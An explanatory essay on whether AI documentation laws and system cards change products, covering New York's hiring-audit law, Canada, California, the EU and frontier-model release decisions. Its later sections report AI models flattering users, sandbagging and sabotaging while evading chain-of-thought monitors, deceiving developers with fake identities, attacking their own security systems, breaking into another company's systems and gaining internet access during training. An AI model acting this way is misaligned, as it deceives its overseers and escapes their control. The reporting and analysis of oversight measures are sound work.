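*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

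Auditors calculate the ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for model cards. Ratios for small groups can be unstable. In a worked example in the city's rules, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

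US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), confirms that the law doesn't require any specific action based on an audit's results, although laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the disclosure law.

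### How employers can fall outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the narrow definition in the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose two employers use the same software to score job candidates. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in deciding whom to advance, with 30% each for work experience and a writing test, so the law covers the tool. The second gives the score 30%, experience 40% and the writing test 30%, so it doesn't need an audit unless it also lets the score overrule other conclusions.

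The first employer could avoid the law by copying the second employer's weights. The software would then have slightly less influence on who gets a job, but it would be just as biased, and nobody would have to test it. Job seekers can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employer the law covers.

### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and contacting employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of automated tools. Only 11 employers had published both.

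Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and only some of them would be breaches. The figures therefore can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law.

| Why the students might find nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
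| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

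The compliance rate depends on how many of the employers used a tool that the law covers. If 20 did, the rate based on the 18 audit reports would be 90%. If 300 did, it would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance." An outsider can confirm that some employers complied but can't identify the ones that didn't.

Employers' answers suggest that many rely on the law's narrow scope. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

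The sample came mostly from organisations that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But trained students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, after clicking through an average of 17 or more pages, and an ordinary job seeker would probably do no better.

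### What the published audits leave out

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In the smaller set that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, so none came from comparing men with women overall.

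Some organisations published unflattering results, but others may have hidden them. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool.

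An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, since a job applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If an employer thinks it has a one in 100 chance of paying that, its expected fine is $5,475, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

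Many of the published figures are also hard to trust. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In their example, the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose 20 more people apply whose sex the auditor doesn't know, and all of them are women. If the tool rejects all 20, the selection rate for women falls to 40/120 and the impact ratio falls to 0.67. If it advances all 20, the ratio rises to 1.

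Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of extreme assumption about each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing information were distributed like the others.

About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data rather than data from real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too little data of its own. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores should come out about equal for every group, regardless of how the real software scores people.

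Even an audit based on real applicants may describe other companies' hiring. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. For example, a bank could post a reassuring ratio based mostly on data from an airline that used a different cut-off score.

### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

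The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but it received very few. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

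The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and about the quality of the data. The department had made little use of the city's technology experts, who were available to help.

Researchers and campaigners had already found audits posted by all 32 companies. An employer that posted an imperfect audit was therefore more likely to be reviewed than one that posted nothing, which gives employers a reason not to publish audits.

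The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But it had hardly looked for any, and the missing documents don't show whether non-compliance is widespread. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

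Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, one of the firms that conduct these audits most often, so they have a commercial interest in employers expecting it too.

Some signs suggest they may be right. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a department with more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

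A bigger budget doesn't show that the law is being enforced, however. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, reviewed the law in August and described no case brought since the Comptroller's audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including their hiring, but doesn't change what private employers must do.

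### Whether any hiring tool changed

The clearest evidence of a changed decision comes from one employer that replied to Wright and colleagues. To comply with the law, it had chosen not to use automated tools for jobs based in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports employers pulling back because of the law.

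This is an effect on the use of AI, but it doesn't show that hiring became fairer. The employer may have dropped a biased tool or a reasonably good one, and the managers who took over the screening may have been more biased than the software. The law doesn't require an audit of human recruiters, so their bias would probably go unmeasured.

There is even less evidence that anyone improved a tool. Comparing audits of the same tool from different years could reveal improvements, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 with a report from 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't cover it, or ignored the annual deadline.

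The 13 matched reports don't show whether vendors changed their software either. Most lacked a version number or any other sign of whether it had changed, and some seemed to reuse data from the same period as the year before. If the impact ratio for Black women rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have fixed a fault, or different people might have applied. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so a researcher who hadn't saved the old one couldn't compare them.

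Two newer state laws treat test results differently. Cunningham and Witt explain that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. An Illinois employer that finds a serious disparity has a legal reason to change or drop the tool, whether or not it publishes anything.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to notify people about automated tools. It won't require bias audits, but courts hearing discrimination claims may consider evidence of testing, which gives employers a reason to test. A New York employer, by contrast, may worry that a published test will help people who bring claims against it.

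### Canada's scored assessment

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they put an automated decision system into production. The assessment can lead to extra safeguards.

The assessment is a scored questionnaire. A version described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it. The score depends on factors such as the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the possible effects on people. This score places the system at one of four impact levels.

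The level determines which safeguards the directive requires. For example, departments must consult at least one outside expert at levels 2 and 3, and should consult at least two at level 4, according to peer review guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a department must complete a new assessment with updated information to lower a system's level, because adopting the required safeguards isn't enough. Departments must also review their published assessments on a schedule and whenever what a system does changes.

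The department must finish the document before launch, and a high score leads to more scrutiny, so the document has a better chance of affecting a release than New York's audit has. But the department answers the questions itself, as Microsoft's product teams do, and more favorable answers could mean less work for it.

Compliance was poor at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also reported that the Department of National Defence had not done a required assessment. These reports date from early in the policy's life, so they are a poor guide to current compliance.

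Other departments have since published assessments. An immigration and refugee lawyer interviewed for a report, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, reads them to understand how Canada's immigration agency uses algorithms in decisions about his clients, such as whether they can legally work. A lawyer who learns that an algorithm influenced a decision may be able to challenge it, but someone who finds a low impact ratio on a New York employer's website can do little except apply elsewhere or complain.

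The government has reviewed the directive several times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. An assessment published after launch comes too late for outsiders to influence the launch.

None of this is evidence that an assessment improved a system, since a department might have planned the same safeguards anyway.

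### Legal versions of the datasheet

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law's stated aim is to help consumers compare AI systems and decide how much to trust them.

The law covers more than the largest AI companies. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) warns that a company that materially modifies someone else's model may also have to publish a disclosure. The law has only a few exemptions, including one for systems built for national security and available only to federal bodies.

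OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define the term, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data in broad terms, without details about particular datasets. Both companies said their data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anthropic also said that collecting public web pages brings in personal information, and that it uses technical measures to make this information less likely to appear in its models' answers.

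A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books would learn almost nothing from a statement that the data may include copyrighted works. A consumer would also struggle to compare two chatbots if both companies made that statement. The disclosures may be accurate and satisfy the law, but they are much less specific than the datasheets that Gebru and colleagues proposed.

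These summaries also come too late to influence data collection for existing models. A developer may think harder about its next dataset because it will have to describe the data publicly, but such a general description puts little pressure on the developer. If a company replaced a questionable source of medical records with a properly licensed one, the published summary might not change.

AB 2013 doesn't set a specific penalty for companies that don't comply. Several major developers hadn't published the required disclosures by early 2026, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law days before it took effect.

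The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, calls for developers to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. For larger companies, that means the top 10% of domains by volume. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

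A newspaper could use a list of domains to check whether its site was among a developer's main sources, and then ask for payment or removal. It couldn't find out which articles the developer had used, and a small website might not appear on the list even if the developer had copied every page. The template is therefore more useful to large publishers than to novelists.

### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems

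The AI Act's most demanding documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

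According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

In December 2026, a company can therefore sell hiring software in the EU without meeting the AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. Some companies have started preparing anyway, including the start-up whose developers put technical documentation in the "Money Pit" corner of their chart. Companies that saw little value in the documentation now have more than a year longer to produce it.

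The same regulation also banned some products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that since 2 December 2026 companies may not sell AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. A ban makes clear what a company has to change, whereas the effect of a documentation duty depends mostly on what somebody does with the document. Lawmakers can't ban every tool that might treat someone unfairly, so documentation still has a role where the right decision depends on the details.

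### Compliance and changed products

Penalties don't explain the pattern of compliance very well. Researchers found few audits under New York's law, even though it has daily fines. Three of the best-known AI companies published their documents on time under California's law, which has no specific penalty.

Clear scope probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI can hardly deny that it develops generative AI, and journalists would notice if it published nothing. A New York employer can say that its managers give more weight to an interview than to a software score, and nobody outside the company can check this.

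A vague summary of training data reveals little about a company, but a low impact ratio might help someone sue it. Companies may comply most readily with laws that make them reveal the least, so a high compliance rate could mean that a law requires too little. Three companies are weak evidence for a general pattern, and the two laws differ in many other ways.

Inspection could make New York's fines more of a threat, but only if inspectors also examine employers that have posted nothing. They could ask how much weight those employers give to software scores and request records to support the answer. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that cities collect all audits in one public place and keep the old ones, which would make missing and altered audits easier to spot.

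Better compliance wouldn't necessarily mean better products. An employer can commission a careful audit every year, post it prominently, and keep using a tool that rejects too many Black applicants. For disclosure to improve the tool, someone who reads the audit has to be able to act on it. Under Illinois's law, that reader could be a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. In Canada, it could be an expert who sees the plans before launch, if the department has to answer the expert's objections.

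Compliance figures can miss even the largest changes. The employer that stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs had nothing to audit, so a search of its website would find no audit, just as it would for an employer that was ignoring the law. If many employers abandoned biased tools because of Local Law 144, the number of posted audits might fall.

To find out whether a law changed products, researchers need to track the products as well as the documents. The EU's postponement gives them until December 2027 to record which hiring tools companies sell in Europe, test how those tools treat different groups, and ask vendors what they plan to change. They could repeat the tests a year after the rules take effect and compare the results with those for similar tools sold only in countries without such rules.

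## System cards and release decisions at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies describe their safety tests in far more detail than New York employers describe their hiring tools. But a system card, like a model card, usually appears after the company has decided to release the model, so the card can't have prompted that decision.

Knowing that it will publish a system card could still influence what a company does before publication. A manager who knows that any bad test result will appear in the card may order tests sooner, pay for another safeguard or postpone the launch. Companies rarely release internal records that would show this, so most of the evidence comes from comparing what a company knew, what it did and when it published.

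### From a safety test to a system card

Most frontier companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds for abilities such as hacking. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

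At OpenAI, testers measure what a model can do, and staff write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to use both reports in its decisions and publish them with each new model.

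OpenAI can report the same test result to its leaders in an internal report and to the public in a system card. The internal report is more likely to change the launch because the leaders see it while they can still stop the release. As with product reviews at Microsoft and Meta, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the product.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon made it free to the public. About three weeks after the first release, it published a model card, which outside researchers criticised as sparse. Google said it had tested the model for safety and that the release was experimental. In June, Google disclosed in a longer technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, but not the critical level in Google's framework.

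Google may have tested the model carefully, but it published the card too late to help anyone who had to decide in March whether to use the model. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, but that promise evidently wasn't enough to make Google delay the launch until the card was ready.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. Writing less about a less capable model is reasonable, but OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier, much as New York employers decide whether the law covers their hiring tools.

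On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained why it had released the model. The model had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery to check their impression. It released the model because of the good test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

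A system card probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and a card based on its existing tests would have looked reassuring. A card could have made a difference if OpenAI had been required to include the testers' doubts and someone had been reluctant to publish them alongside a decision to launch.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. This gives testers more power over future releases, but public embarrassment, rather than documentation, prompted the change.

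### Anthropic's restricted model

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. It also published a system card. According to the card, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, hadn't required the restriction.

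Anthropic therefore seems to have acted on its test results and its own judgement. The restriction presumably cost it sales, although saying that a product is too powerful to sell is also good advertising. But Anthropic did not invent the danger. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

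On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Mythos Preview card had by then given outsiders about two months' warning of what such models could do. A card published that early is more useful than one published on launch day, though nothing suggests that it made Anthropic wait.

### What the Critical rating required of GPT-6 Astra

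The best evidence that a published document changed a frontier release comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where the document was the company's safety framework rather than a system card.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

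| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some frontier training |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and described the limits on its release |
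| 3 September | Released Astra with a system card |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its preliminary conclusion the night before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

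Further tests supported the rating. Experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a malicious file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes the extra protections, which included isolated training systems, monitors that can stop the model while it is working, and training to refuse harmful requests. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

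In tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse some requests, OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring.

The extra monitoring increased the computing needed for development by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also hinder people using Astra to defend their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

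OpenAI might have taken many of these steps without a framework. During an earlier test of hacking ability, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Any company would want better security after that, and OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the incident. The 7 August pause is harder to explain this way, because Astra wasn't involved in the break-in and the pause came within a day of the conclusion that Astra might be Critical.

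OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, long before it had a model near the Critical threshold. Without that threshold, its managers would have had to argue about how much hacking ability was too much while delaying the release of a valuable product. The framework probably didn't determine every safeguard, but it made adding none much harder to defend.

### What Astra's card disclosed

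OpenAI published the system card two days after announcing that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Like many recent models, Astra writes out reasoning before it acts, and OpenAI's monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card, acknowledges the card's most useful disclosure, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage.

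Journalists used OpenAI's disclosure of the loss of visibility, which Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, treated as more consequential than the improvements OpenAI was promoting. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left it out. But the disclosure only informed critics and did not stop OpenAI, which knew about the problem before the launch, from releasing Astra.

Outsiders could also test OpenAI's claims. In one set of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. But less than a month after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. For example, Astra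 created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both results can be correct. The two organisations set different tasks, and Astra often seemed to detect that the institute's world wasn't real. But someone who read only OpenAI's results would have had too much confidence in the model. In December, the institute said it had evidence supporting OpenAI's Critical rating. With its safeguards off and nobody defending, Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although a setup error had given the model some extra access at the start.

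### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone than earlier models to deceive people and exceed its instructions.

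Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a stunt, but doubted it was. Cancelling a release is a damaging way to attract attention, and this announcement came the day before a major OpenAI event, when some users were threatening to switch to Anthropic and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The reported reason for the cancellation was a set of test results, which a company can act on without publishing anything. The system card may have been a secondary factor. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to publish results showing that the model was less trustworthy than one it had just called its most aligned yet, or omit them and risk someone else finding the problem. That is a plausible reason to cancel, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI considered it.

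OpenAI cancelled one version but kept the underlying model for use in later versions, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. This gives a broader view of the industry's openness than a few famous launches can.

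| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December 2025, gave IBM 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the two lowest scorers disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. It concludes that companies' scores depend mainly on how much they choose to prioritise transparency, because the industry has little incentive to be open.

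The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that its researchers made several indicators stricter that year. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney, and left out some companies scored in 2024. Without xAI and Midjourney, the 2025 average would be about 45.

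Who prepares a company's report may also affect how much it discloses. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that writes its own report can include facts it hasn't published elsewhere.

The index measures what companies tell the public, so it can't show whether they make good release decisions. A company could score 95 and launch a model that its own testers thought was dangerous.

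### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A safety framework can restrain a company only if the company can't quietly loosen it. In *Silent Revision*, published in September, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 companies' frameworks and compared successive versions one commitment at a time. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how binding it was or what would trigger it. Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

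Eight of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly announced 140 of them. Another 134 were partly announced, which means that the account mentioned the commitment, or its general type, without explaining what had changed. The remaining 118 were silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

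lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The study's headline findings use the strict rate, but the lenient rate is closer to what most people would call a silent change.

One change was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version removed the figure and the dates, although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number, outsiders will find it harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

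Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as strengthening the frameworks, the share falls to just under half of all changes.

By the strict measure, companies were also silent about 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that displays a policy to outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say little about what it loosens. But the study can't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may just be proud of the new parts.

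Some companies make changes easier to find than others. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, which had 86 material changes. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding, and Zhu made the final decisions without a second person coding independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or partly announced. Their labels still showed that around half of the changes were silent by the strict measure, and that most were weakenings.

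### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties on 1 January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

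These companies must also publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and explaining how involved outside evaluators were. A system card can serve as this report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework.

A three-week delay like Google's in 2025 would now be legally risky, though a company might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts. The law wouldn't have covered GPT-4o's flattery, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

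SB 53 also doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a developer can publish alarming results and still release the model if its own framework allows this. If it doesn't, the developer can change the framework and explain why.

Zhu argues that the required justification isn't enough, because a company can explain its reasons without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes making companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The strict silent rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

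Readers may also have to follow a company's commitments across several documents. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the equivalent European rules. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that the company had moved its commitments on security audits there without mentioning the move in its account of the revision.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged review

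OpenAI has begun to require documents earlier in a model's life. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about how risky an activity is, which aviation and nuclear power already use.

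A team can list 40 test results in a system card and leave readers to work out whether the model is safe, but in a safety case it has to state a conclusion and defend it. For example, the team might claim that a model can't reach the internet during training, and support the claim with the design of the network and with failed attempts by other models to break out. A reviewer could then look for a gap, such as a software update that briefly opens a connection, and refuse to let training continue until the team closes it.

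OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new arrangements. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

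These reviews are approval gates that come early enough to change what the company builds. The first review matters because a model that can hack other companies is dangerous before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a system card published at launch comes too late to prevent harm during training.

OpenAI says it is working towards rigorous safety cases, but expects them to be hard to achieve because more capable models behave in new and complicated ways. A weak safety case could also do harm by making a launch look better justified than it is. How many models fail a review, and what OpenAI does with them, will be better evidence of whether the procedure affects releases than the fact that it exists.

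### Publicity or commitments

Critics can reasonably call system cards publicity, because companies choose most of the tests and write up the results themselves. The clearest support for this view is that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without system cards when waiting for them would have been inconvenient. The GPT-4o update supports it less directly, because the model looked good on the tests OpenAI chose while OpenAI's own testers had doubts.

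Outsiders also can't check most published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 test results for 5,816 models. About 96% of the model and test combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, and 98% had results from only one organisation. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. These were mostly ordinary tests of ability, but safety tests that involve dangerous information are unlikely to be easier to repeat.

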